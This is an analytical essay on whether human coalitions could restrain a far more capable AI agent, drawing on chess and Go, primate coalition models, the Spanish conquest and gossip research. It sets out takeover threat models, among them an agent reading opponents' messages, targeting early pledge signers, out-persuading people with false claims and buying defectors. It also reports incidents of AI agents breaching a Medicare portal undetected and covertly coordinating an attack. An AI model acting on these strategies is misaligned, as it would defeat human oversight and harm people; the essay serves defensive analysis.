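In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. This World Team played whichever move got the most votes. Microsoft, which hosted the game, worried that the crowd would lose quickly, as another online crowd had against Anatoly Karpov in 1996, so it recruited four strong players aged 14 to 19 to analyze each position and recommend moves. It also set up a public forum where the voters could argue.

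Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but he said he had never spent so much time analyzing a game. Much of the credit for the resistance went to one of the four advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush. She collected the forum's suggestions, and the objections to them, in one large tree of possible moves. Stronger players began sending her their ideas. The crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, including one where the other three advisers all preferred a different move.

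This arrangement made good use of a crowd. Many people looked for moves, a much smaller number tested them, and one trusted person explained the result to everybody else. But it also exposed the team to her mistakes. On move 54, the voters followed her into a losing line, although another adviser had recommended a move that would have drawn, according to later computer analysis. Four moves later, when the game was already lost, an email mix-up delayed her advice, and the voters chose a weaker move by 49% to 44%.

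Kasparov had help too, since he sometimes consulted two other players. He revealed afterwards that he had been reading the forum where the crowd discussed its plans. A coalition that organizes in public has to expect an AI agent to read its discussions as well.

In 2025 the crowd did better, drawing a game on Chess.com against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he faced about 143,000 opponents. The game lasted about six and a half weeks. According to LatestLY, the crowd voted on each move, each side had 24 hours per move, and Chess.com had predicted that Carlsen would win by a wide margin. The game was freestyle chess, which randomizes the starting positions of the back-row pieces, so neither side could rely much on memorized openings.

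The crowd again had expert help. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, lists five coaches, including the grandmaster Benjamin Bok. On the fifth move, 35% of the voters chose a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and it received only about 700 fewer votes than the move they played. After that the team became more organized. Its members picked out the moves that would ruin their position and tried to agree on answers to Carlsen's possible moves. Carlsen said that after the opening they hadn't given him a single chance.

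The number of people who signed up exaggerates how many took part in each move. People cast 508,000 votes during the game, which lasted 32 moves by Chess.com's count. That is about 16,000 votes per move, or roughly 11% of those who had signed up.

Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, notes that Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of around 70,000 in 2024 and that Carlsen beat a team of his fellow Norwegians in 2014. Carlsen also drew with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11. Including the 143,000-player tie and the games against Karpov and Kasparov, the crowds lost four games and drew two.

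Expert advice alone could probably explain the 2025 draw, regardless of the crowd's size. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* mentions the advisers alongside the team when it praises the play as solid and accurate. Carlsen was rated about 2,840, and a player needs to reach 2,500 to become a grandmaster. A player rated 2,500 would be roughly 340 points behind him, facing odds of about 7 to 1, and draws are common in slow games between players that close. The crowd mainly succeeded by following good advice most of the time, which is valuable but suggests that a crowd plays about as well as the best thinking it can recognize.

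### Starting with an extra piece

The gap between a grandmaster and a top chess program is much larger. To make a game between them interesting, the program has to give odds, which means starting without one or more of its pieces. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, have created versions specifically to play this way.

The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players, played a version of Leela that started without a knight. Each player had three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* records that he won one game, drew two and lost 13. His score of 12.5% was much better than that of other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version without winning any. By the Elo formula, a 4% score means the engine was about 550 points ahead of them even without its knight.

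Nakamura then played 14 games in which the engine started without a rook, which is worth more than a knight. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that the engine won 9.5 to 4.5, even though Nakamura also had the first move in eight of the games. His 32% score corresponds to a gap of about 130 rating points, compared with about 340 when the engine gave up a knight. The larger advantage helped less than Nakamura had expected, partly because the engine ran on better hardware.

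According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the engine catches up by keeping the position so complicated that its opponent eventually overlooks something. It gradually reduces its disadvantage until one serious error makes the game close, and then it usually wins through the opponent's smaller errors. In games where the human started a rook ahead, no human won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by a second engine. Some players lost with 90% to 92%.

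People do better when they have more time. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played a match against a version of Leela that started without a knight, with an hour for each player plus 30 seconds per move. He won two games, lost one and drew five. The developers soon improved the engine, and a forum poster in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* called beating grandmasters under these conditions a realistic goal for the near future. By 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project was testing much larger odds. Its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games in which the engine gave up its queen for a single knight.

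Humans might begin a conflict with an AI agent in a similar position, since they own the buildings, the power stations and most of the machines. The chess results suggest that this advantage helps most when people use it early, while the situation is simple and they have time to think. It would help less if the agent could keep them busy with one complicated problem after another. But these results all concern individuals, and a well-organized crowd with a full day for each move would presumably make much better use of an extra knight than Nakamura could in three minutes.

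### A blind spot in Go

Go programs have been much stronger than human professionals for years, yet amateurs have beaten some of the best. Researchers trained a second program to search for weaknesses in a leading Go program, and found that the leading program often failed to detect that an opponent was slowly surrounding one of its large groups of stones. An amateur who would have lost badly in ordinary play learned to exploit this weakness and beat the program repeatedly, without a computer's help during the games.

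Developers tried to fix the weakness by training their programs on games in which an opponent used the trick. This made the original attack harder, but researchers could still beat the improved versions by training new attacking programs. Some weaknesses of this kind may be difficult to remove completely.

Chess players also look for weaknesses in stronger engines. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, a player says that a version of the chess engine Leela that starts without its queen kept repeating the same moves, so he could reuse what he had learned from earlier games. Someone replied that upcoming updates would make this harder.

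The Go results also show why a single number for the capability gap can mislead. Elo's formula assumes that if one player is much stronger than a second, and the second is much stronger than a third, the first will easily beat the third. In Go, the program beat the professionals, who would have beaten the amateur, but the amateur beat the program.

Looking for a weakness is one kind of thinking that benefits from numbers, because only one person has to succeed. If each of 1,000 people independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of them will is 63%. With 5,000 people, it is above 99%. The others then only need to recognize the discovery and copy it. This advantage disappears if everyone searches in the same place, or if the flaw is too obscure for any human to find. A program found the one in Go, for example. An AI agent might also repair the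 flaw before people could use it, especially if it could read their messages.

### How far the games carry over

Having more people would probably help most against an AI agent in activities where their contributions add up, such as withholding money or labor, or searching for flaws. Planning a response, or understanding what the agent is trying to do, depends much more on the coalition's most capable members and on whether the others listen to them. If the agent were far more capable than even those members, adding ordinary planners would do little. The coalition would then need a material advantage large enough to survive its own mistakes, or a weakness the agent hadn't noticed.

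However, chess and Go are poor substitutes for an open-ended conflict, because both players can see the whole board, take turns, and know what counts as winning. An AI agent could hide what it was doing, and it might act thousands of times while a crowd was still voting. It could also offer coalition members incentives to change sides, which a chess engine can't do. Even the crowd's best result, a draw, would probably leave the agent with much of its power.

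The rules of a board game also protect the stronger player. Carlsen's opponents were not allowed to lock him out of the website, and Nakamura could not win by unplugging the computer. Outside those rules, even the strongest chess engine is helpless once its operator closes the program. Foragers were bound by no such rules when they ambushed a man they couldn't beat in a fair fight. Games therefore show fairly well what happens when people try to outthink a stronger mind where it is strongest, but they show very little about whether people could avoid having to do so.

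## Whether humans would unite against a powerful AI agent or back it

People facing a powerful AI agent might gain a great deal by helping it, whereas none of Carlsen's 143,000 opponents stood to gain by helping him win. Each person would have to decide whether to join the coalition against the agent, stay out of the way, or take the agent's side, so a coalition strong enough to win might never form.

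### Strong enough, and worth joining

In *A model for within-group coalitionary aggression among males*, van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel (2004) set two conditions for a coalition among male primates. It must be feasible, meaning its members can beat the target together. It must also be profitable, meaning at least one member gains and none loses, after accounting for the risk of injury and the effort of maintaining the alliance.

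The coalitions that could win aren't always the ones that would gain from winning. Two high-ranking males can always beat a low-ranking one, but they already outrank him, so they gain nothing new. Two low-ranking males would gain a lot by beating the alpha, but they may be too weak to do it.

Some coalitions move their members up the ranks, as the attack on Pimu did for Alofu. Others leave the ranks unchanged and only reduce how much the top male can keep for himself. Biologists use the word "leveling" only for the second kind. Pandit and van Schaik (2003), in *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males*, worked out when leveling coalitions are possible. They assumed that each male fathers fewer infants than the male just above him, by a fixed fraction b, and that a coalition's strength equals its members' combined success at fathering infants, because males with more at stake fight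 harder.

Suppose b is 0.3. For every 100 infants the top male fathers, the next two father 70 and 49, or 119 together, so those two can beat him. If b is 0.5, the males below him father 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. Their total never reaches 100 however many males there are, so even all of them together would lose, and leveling is impossible when b is one half or more.

Baboons seem to fit this pattern. Males form leveling coalitions in East Africa but not in southern Africa, where top males tend to monopolize fathering. This evidence is only suggestive, because leveling itself makes fathering more equal, so b is almost impossible to measure separately.

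Success is a poor measure of strength among foragers, because a man with no children could still shoot an arrow. It may be a better measure of an AI agent's strength, if the agent can use the money and computing power it takes to become more capable. People would then have to act before the agent held more of those resources than all of them combined.

Pandit and van Schaik thought their model could explain the large coalitions of human foragers without invoking weapons or a shared morality. Few forager men have more than one wife, so no man can father a large share of the children, and language makes a big coalition easier to organize. If they are right, foragers could keep upstarts from dominating partly because an upstart had little to monopolize, and an AI agent might have much more.

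In the model, most of the males who join a leveling coalition are in the middle or lower ranks, because high-ranking males do better under the existing arrangement. Van Schaik and colleagues expect the males just below the top to form coalitions of two or three and try to take the top place. Among humans, the executives and officials who worked most closely with a powerful AI agent might be best able to act against it, but they might also have the least to gain from leveling it, and some would probably rather control it.

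### Why the weak may help the strong

Ihara used his contest formula to work out which side, if any, a bystander to a fight would join. In his three models, two of three animals of unequal strength are fighting, and the third can help either of them or stay out. Each animal on the losing side incurs a penalty. The models differ only in whether winning allies each receive the full prize, split it equally, or divide it in proportion to their strength.

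Take three animals with strengths of 6, 3 and 2. (These numbers are an illustration and not Ihara's.) The prize is worth 100 and losing costs 10. The synergy factor s is 2, which doubles the allies' combined strength. The two strongest animals are fighting and the weakest has to choose. With its help, the strongest would win 84% of the time (16/19), while the middle animal would win 62.5% of the time (10/16). After subtracting the expected cost of losing, the weakest animal gains on average:

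| How allies share the prize | Helping the strongest | Helping the middle animal |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets all of it | 82.6 | 58.8 |
| Equal halves | 40.5 | 27.5 |
| In proportion to strength | 19.5 | 21.3 |

If every ally gets the full prize, or half of it, the weakest animal should join the side that is more likely to win. If allies divide the prize by strength, the weakest would get only a quarter by joining the strongest animal, but two fifths by joining the middle one. It should then join the middle animal, because the larger share makes up for the lower chance of winning. When the strongest and the weakest are fighting, the middle animal should help the weakest for the same reason.

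Biologists call it a revolutionary coalition when weaker individuals act together against a stronger one. In a conservative coalition, stronger individuals act together against a weaker one. In a bridging coalition, a stronger and a weaker individual act together against one ranked between them.

Ihara proved that the example holds generally. When allies each get the full prize or split it equally, the two weaker animals never combine against the strongest, whatever their strengths, and the weakest may help the strongest instead. When allies divide the prize according to strength, the two weaker animals can combine against the strongest only if s is greater than 1 + 2k, where k is the cost of losing divided by the value of the prize.

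Even then, the coalition is fragile. In the example, the weakest animal would switch to the strongest animal's side if the loss from defeat were 20 instead of 10, or if s fell from 2 to 1.5. Poor coordination therefore makes a coalition less likely to win and also gives its members a reason to change sides.

The results depend on details that may not matter much in real life. In an earlier model of Ihara's, where losing carried no penalty and an attacker could choose whom to fight, only revolutionary coalitions formed. None of the three newer models includes friendship, although there is growing evidence that animals consider it when choosing allies.

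With those reservations, the models suggest that whether humans would unite against an AI agent or back it depends largely on what it does with its power. An agent that could make all its helpers rich would resemble the model in which each ally gets the full prize, since one helper's reward would not reduce another's. Each person would do best by backing it, however badly its opponents fared.

An agent that took a fixed good from everyone, such as farmland or the final say over laws, would be closer to the model in which allies divide the prize by strength. Its helpers could expect only a tiny share of what it took, but people might still be tempted to help. Suppose the agent is 100 times as strong as each of two people, and s is still 2. By Ihara's formula, one person should help the other only if the harm from losing would be less than about 1% of the prize. Otherwise, that person would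 do better to help the agent for a 1% share. A large crowd would have much better odds than two people, but the agent could also make losing worse by threatening its opponents.

The models rest on the assumption that allies receive what they were promised. An agent that had won might have no more use for its human helpers and no reason to keep its promises to them. People who expected that would have much less reason to take its side.

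### What male primates do

Ihara also collected 19 samples of coalitions among male primates from earlier studies. Revolutionary coalitions were the most common type in only five of them. Some of the samples were:

| Males | Coalitions | Conservative | Bridging | Revolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese macaques | 99 | 71% | 24% | 5% |
| Crested macaques | 128 | 69% | 19% | 13% |
| Bonnet macaques | 1,188 | 50% | 37% | 13% |
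| Vervet monkeys | 62 | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| Chimpanzees (Mahale) | 19 | 32% | 42% | 26% |
| Chimpanzees (Taï) | 13 | 8% | 31% | 62% |

The chimpanzee samples are very small, and the share of coalitions that are revolutionary varies within a species. Among Barbary macaques, it ranged from 8% to 58% across six samples.

In *Temporal dynamics and fitness consequences of coalition formation in male primates*, Neumann, Kulik and colleagues (2022) tracked the ranks of male crested macaques in two wild groups in Sulawesi for four months after each coalition. Males who took part ranked higher than expected afterwards and their targets lower, with the biggest difference between 10 and 30 days after the coalition. Neumann and colleagues recorded 16 revolutionary coalitions but never saw males combine to push a rival away from a fertile female, which is what they counted as leveling. The weaker males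 joined forces against stronger ones, apparently to raise their own rank. A revolutionary coalition can therefore leave a group just as unequal as before, as Alofu's did.

They also question the assumption that conservative coalitions never benefit their members. High-ranking males who attacked weaker males together seemed to keep ranks they would otherwise have lost, for example as they aged. If that is right, those at the top have a reason to act together before anyone challenges them.

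### How an alliance can appear suddenly

The animals in Ihara's model know everyone's strength and calculate their best move. In *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008) assumed only that individuals remember who has fought beside them and who against them.

The simulated groups vary in size, often with 20 individuals, and their members have very unequal fighting abilities. When two individuals start a fight, others who notice may help one of them, and are more likely to help someone they like. A coalition's strength follows Lanchester's square law, so its size counts for more than its members' ability. Afterwards, the winners like each other more and opponents like each other less. All these feelings fade with time.

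A small change in conditions could suddenly take a group from having no alliances to having at least one very strong alliance whose members always supported each other. This happened when groups became larger, when members noticed more fights or joined in more readily, or when feelings took longer to fade.

Gavrilets and colleagues then let individuals die and be replaced by newcomers. If the newcomers copied the friendships of a parent or role model, the biggest alliance won more fights and so gained more recruits. Within several generations it could include the whole group, and its members did about equally well despite their unequal strength. But in some runs the alliance was fairly stable while at least one outsider remained, then fell apart soon after everyone had joined, because its members had only each other to fight.

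If people behave like this, weak opposition to an AI agent today is little evidence of how strong opposition would be after a few more people started paying attention. The agent might even be the outsider that kept a human alliance together. However, friendships in the model depend mainly on winning. When losing together made individuals like each other less, the simulated groups had more trouble forming several alliances. If an AI agent won the early conflicts, its opponents might blame one another.

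Gavrilets and colleagues warn against applying their model directly to people today, who weigh downsides and risks and follow cultural traditions that the model leaves out. They also speculate about why equality might have collapsed when the first states arose. Control over weapons, information and food may have come to matter more than the number of people on each side. The square law would then no longer apply, and an alliance of equals would become unstable. A human alliance against an AI agent that controlled the same things would face the same problem.

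### Leaving it to somebody else

Even if everyone would be better off without an upstart, each person may prefer that others take the risk of removing him. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* (2021) describes the power that Boehm's foragers mobilized against would-be rulers as a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped. Economists use the term "free-riders" for people who benefit without contributing. Those who leave the punishing to others are second-order free-riders.

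*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) shows how coordination can ease this problem. In earlier models, punishers acted alone and automatically. In this paper's model, individuals who are willing to punish first signal that they are. Signaling lowers their payoff enough that nobody gains by signaling and then failing to punish. In the main example, it lowers their payoff as much as punishing one free-rider alone would. If enough others signal too, they punish together, and if not, they do nothing. A would-be punisher with no support therefore bears the loss from signaling, but not the loss from punishing everyone else alone.

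Punishers also lose less as more people join. In the same example, each punisher's loss is inversely proportional to the square of the number of punishers. If one person acting alone would lose 36 units, six people would lose 1 unit each, or 6 in total.

Free-riders persist in the model. A punisher does better than a non-punisher only when his group has just enough punishers for the punishment to succeed, so that it would fail without him. Any additional punisher makes himself worse off by joining a punishment that would have happened anyway. If group members are unrelated, a population ends up with either no punishers or a lasting mixture of punishers and free-riders. The average member is better off with the mixture than with no punishers.

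People could organize against an AI agent with conditional pledges, such as a pledge to strike only if 10,000 colleagues make the same pledge. These would work roughly like the signals in Boyd and colleagues' model, provided that people who don't mean it have some reason not to sign. But they assume that a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt any of the punishers, which may be false of a very capable agent. They also assume that the target doesn't respond to the signals. An AI agent that could read the pledges might go after the first people to sign, while there were still too few of them to act.

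Knowing that others are willing to punish can reassure people that they won't be alone, but it can also tempt them to leave the punishing to others. Konishi, Oe and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, tested whether anger helps to overcome that temptation. They gave 102 students descriptions of fairly mild offenses, sometimes adding that most earlier participants had thought the offense extremely bad, and sometimes that most had thought it not terribly bad. Students who read that others condemned an offense were more outraged by it and more willing to impose a fine. The effects were small, and the fine was imaginary, so the students risked nothing by choosing it.

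People may also leave punishment to whoever can do it most easily. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups tacitly relied on their strongest member to punish, even when that member lost money by doing so. With an AI agent, the strongest member might be a government or the company that runs it. This would work well if that member acted, but a company that earned money from the agent would have a reason to hold back while everyone else waited for it.

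Another remedy is to punish free-riders. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (2026) gives the example of the Turkana, East African herders whose communities maintain cooperation in war by punishing cowardice and desertion. But this requires a community that already agrees which side its members should fight for.

### Cortés and his allies

The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows what can happen when people disagree about whom to fight. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. The Mexica, often called the Aztecs, dominated much of the region from the island city of Tenochtitlan. Their long-standing enemies in Tlaxcala first fought the Spaniards, then allied with them. In 1520 the Mexica drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men, and Tlaxcala sheltered the survivors. In 1521 he besieged the city with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands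 of Indigenous allies, and it fell that August.

Historians disagree about why the Spanish won. Jared Diamond emphasizes steel, horses and European diseases. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), argues that disease, divisions among Indigenous peoples and steel weapons were all important, and that the Spaniards would probably have failed if any one had been missing. Ross Hassig gives the Indigenous allies a larger role. On his account, Spanish weapons and horsemen could break an enemy formation, but only the allies' much larger forces could take advantage of it, and their leaders had their own aims. Camilla Townsend puts more weight on the gap in technology.

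If Restall or Hassig is right, the Spaniards could not have won so quickly against a united opposition. But the Tlaxcalans had good reason to side with them. They saw the Mexica as the dominant power and the Spaniards as a small force that could help bring it down, and they had no way of knowing how many more Spaniards would follow. People could make the same mistake with an AI agent by using it against a human rival without meaning to give it power over themselves.

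The allies' rewards varied. Tlaxcala kept its own government and won privileges from the Spanish crown. The town of Huejotzingo had also helped Cortés, but in 1560 its leaders wrote to the king of Spain that heavy tribute was ruining them. The Mexica empire was gone by then, so they could not turn to it for help.

The comparison has limits. Smallpox killed a great many people on both sides of the alliance, and nobody had planned it. The Spaniards were also human and depended on their allies for food and shelter, while an AI agent might need much less from the people who helped it.

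### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People sometimes defend an AI system without being asked to. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained that they had lost a warmer conversational partner, and some described losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users signed petitions and campaigned under the slogan #keep4o, but OpenAI retired the model anyway.

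The users who campaigned for GPT-4o had incentives resembling those in the model where every ally gets the full prize, since one person's enjoyment of GPT-4o took nothing away from anybody else's. Posting a complaint also took little effort. GPT-4o was not an upstart, and there is no sign that it organized the campaign. An AI agent that many people relied on for income or medical advice, and that asked them for help, could presumably raise a much larger defense.

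The outcome in 2026 is more encouraging for anyone who wants to be able to withdraw an AI system. OpenAI controlled the model, and a scattered group of supporters could not stop the company from withdrawing it. OpenAI's 0.1% figure probably understates how many people cared, because free users could no longer choose GPT-4o. Still, most ChatGPT users seem to have accepted the replacement.

### Agreeing to slow down

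Companies and governments could also limit the capability gap before they face an agent they can't control, by agreeing to develop AI more slowly. This is a coalition problem too, because a developer that slows down alone may fall behind.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* is one of these efforts. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right."

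A company can admit evaluators without giving up much, even if its competitors don't, but the value of slowing down depends on how many others do the same. The endorsements are therefore closer to the signals in Boyd and colleagues' model than to the punishment that follows them. They are weaker evidence than those signals because the people making them give up very little. They show that some of the necessary members might be willing to slow down, but they don't commit anyone to doing so.

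Governments could make such a commitment binding. But President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). The United States had just announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, but neither is an agreement to slow down. The dialogue could help each government learn what the other would accept, but a government that expects to lead in AI has much the same reason as a high-ranking baboon to stay out of a leveling coalition.

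## Gossip and ridicule aimed at an AI agent

People can complain about an AI agent even if governments never agree to slow AI down. Foragers usually tried gossip and ridicule before anything harsher. If these could also restrain a far more capable AI agent, people might never have to try anything riskier.

Gossip restrains an upstart in four steps. Someone sees what he did and tells others where he can't hear. The listeners agree that he behaved badly. His standing falls, and he loses something he wanted, such as company, help or people's willingness to take his advice. An AI agent could escape by blocking any one of these steps. Ridicule doesn't need secrecy, since people usually ridicule a target to his face, but it depends even more than gossip on the target minding.

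### Why weaker people gossip

*Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) followed 257 people in the Netherlands for two weeks. Every evening, participants reported in a survey whether anyone had done something they thought was wrong, and how they themselves had responded. The abstract gives 1,507 reports of such behavior, while the methods section gives 1,468. Participants gossiped about the offender in 44.1% of events, confronted him or her in 35.4%, and avoided him or her in 34.8%.

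People with less power than the offender were more likely to gossip and less likely to confront. Converted into odds, the study's estimates imply that each extra point of power over the offender raised the odds of confrontation by about 60% but lowered the odds of gossip by only about 16%. So weaker people mostly give up on confrontation, and gossip only slightly more than stronger people do. Participants also gossiped more and confronted less when they thought the offense was worse, which Molho and colleagues attribute to fear of retaliation.

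People would have good reason to fear confronting a very capable AI agent, so they would probably gossip about it instead. It is unclear whether that would do any good. Molho and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how the punishments affected the offenders, some of whom may never have noticed.

### How large a coalition gossip can hold together

Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, built a mathematical model in which gossip is what allows weaker people to overthrow a stronger one. The model represents the 15 men of a forager band. Each has a dominance score, which combines his drive to dominate with his resentment at being dominated, and which peaks at age 25. A coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by a gossip factor, γ:

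γ = γ_max / (1 + (N/K)^h)

N is the number of coalition members, and γ_max represents how well their language lets them coordinate. Keeping up with more people takes more time, so gossip becomes less effective as the coalition grows. K is the coalition size at which gossip is half as effective, and h determines how steeply its effectiveness declines. The gossip factor has the same role as the synergy factor s in Ihara's contest formula.

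When γ_max is low, the man with the highest score rules. In a typical run, a coalition of all 15 men sometimes outranked him once γ_max reached about 0.15, and always did above about 0.35. No smaller coalition ever took the top position. Equality emerged suddenly, as in the alliance model of Gavrilets and colleagues.

Calmettes and Weiss set K at 150, a rough estimate of how many people someone can gossip with often enough to maintain trust. When they increased the population to 1,500 and made the decline steep, the population split into about ten rival blocs of about 150 people each. They had assumed the figure of 150 when they set K, so the result isn't evidence that equality based on gossip fails beyond that size. They name two larger groups that kept an egalitarian ethos, the Iroquois Confederation and the tribes of 18th-century Montenegro, and suggest that a larger K or a smaller h could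 account for them.

The formula is still useful for thinking about a very strong target. Suppose that all members are equally strong, γ_max is 1, K is 150 and h is 2, the value in most of the simulations. A coalition's strength, measured in members, is then N multiplied by γ:

| Members | Gossip factor | Coalition's strength |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.99 | 14.9 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 75 |
| 300 | 0.20 | 60 |
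| 1,500 | 0.01 | 14.9 |

A coalition that relied on gossip would be strongest with 150 members, when it would be 75 times as strong as one member. A coalition of 1,500 would be no stronger than a coalition of 15. An agent 100 times as strong as each member would therefore outrank a coalition of any size. Calmettes and Weiss didn't make this calculation, and the result is sensitive to h. If h were 1, a coalition would keep getting stronger as it grew, but it would never be more than 150 times as strong as one member.

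Telephones, newspapers and social media have presumably made K much larger than it was in a forager camp. With h at 2, a coalition's maximum strength is half of K, so people would need a K above 2,000 to outrank an agent 1,000 times as strong as each of them. That seems possible, since thousands of strangers can already join in condemning someone they have never met. But the agent could follow their discussion, as Kasparov did in his game against the crowd.

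The model's other assumptions also favor coalitions. Its strongest man has no natural allies because everyone resents him, whereas a powerful AI agent might have many grateful users. Calmettes and Weiss also tested free-riding by multiplying each coalition's score by a random number between 0 (all free-riders) and 1 (no free-riders). The band still became equal, at a slightly higher γ_max, but the coalition that took over always had a number above 0.95. The simulated men could keep trying combinations until they found one with almost no free-riding, but people organizing against an AI agent might not get so many attempts.

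### Finding out what the agent did

In a camp of 30 people, an offense nearly always had a witness. An AI agent acts inside computer systems, where the only record of an offense may be a log that few people can read.

People can't gossip about what an AI agent has done until someone finds out about it. On June 18, 2026, an AI agent gained access to an online portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people. Nobody discovered this until August, and the government didn't hear about it until September 10, twelve weeks after it happened.

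At least ten days of that time passed after the discovery. Better monitoring could help people notice sooner, but it doesn't make them tell anyone. The first to know will often be employees of an AI company, who may risk their jobs by talking. A forager who saw a campmate hide meat had a reason to tell the others, because he was owed a share.

When people hear about an offense by one copy of an AI, they also gain evidence about all the other copies, because copies that run from the same weights tend to behave alike. Gossip about humans lacks this advantage, since one man's violence is little evidence of how his brother will behave. The inference from one copy to another is weaker when different users have given the copies different instructions, and it is useless if people can't find out which model they were dealing with.

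### Talking out of the agent's hearing

Many people now let AI systems draft their email, transcribe their meetings and summarize their messages. Wrangham's plotters had to talk in secret, but a group that wants to discuss an AI agent in secret might be doing so through software that reads every word.

End-to-end encryption offers only partial protection. It prevents anyone from reading a message between the sender's device and the recipient's, but it doesn't hide the message from an AI assistant that can read the unscrambled text on either device.

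One careless member can also expose everyone. If each member independently has a 10% chance of using an assistant whose records the target can access, a conversation among five people has a 59% chance of staying private (0.9⁵), and one among 20 people has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰). Small groups can therefore keep secrets more easily, although a large group is needed against a strong target.

An assistant that reads a message won't necessarily pass it on to the target, since it may run on a different model, belong to a different company and have no connection to the target. But people can't count on this separation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages during their July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. To be certain, people could meet in person and leave their phones elsewhere, but then they could only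 recruit about as fast as foragers did.

The better an AI agent could retaliate, the more people would need a private channel to gossip about it. People complain about chatbots in public every day and have nothing to fear from them. But by the time an agent was dangerous enough for people to need privacy, it might also be very good at listening in.

### Arguing with the accused

After hearing an accusation, people still have to agree on what to think of it, and an AI agent could join that argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

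In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with either an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each kind of human persuader shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems shifted it.

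| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, been paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The AI led the debaters by 6.0 points in the experiment before the coaching and by 4.1 points in the one after it.

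The AI lost its lead and only tied with the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed. A debater's average reply was 54 words long and took about 95 seconds, while the AI without those limits produced 294 words in less than a second. The limits also reduced the AI's factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation would be better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very poor at noticing when they had been told things that weren't true.

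This is a problem for a group trying to judge an AI agent, because an accused agent could answer every listener at once with dozens of claims, and few listeners would pick out the false ones. A human only has time to gossip with so many people, but an agent with many copies wouldn't have that limit. The slowed-down condition suggests that a group could defend itself by making the agent keep its answers short, or by discussing the accusation face to face without the agent.

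The agent might also get people to act. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the opinion experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An agent that spoke to people every day could keep renewing its influence, but the researchers did not test this.

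The experiments also differ from gossip because each participant heard one side of the argument from a stranger, on a policy question in which the AI had nothing at stake. A woman whose sister says an AI agent cheated her might be much harder to persuade, particularly if that agent is the one arguing.

### What ridicule can work on

When the !Kung insulted a hunter's meat, he heard them, remembered it and had to go on living with them. An AI agent may do none of these things. A copy often starts a new session with no memory of the last one except what someone saved in a file, and ridicule aimed at one copy doesn't reach the others. A model may also apologize fluently because it learned to write apologies, so its apology is weak evidence that it will behave differently.

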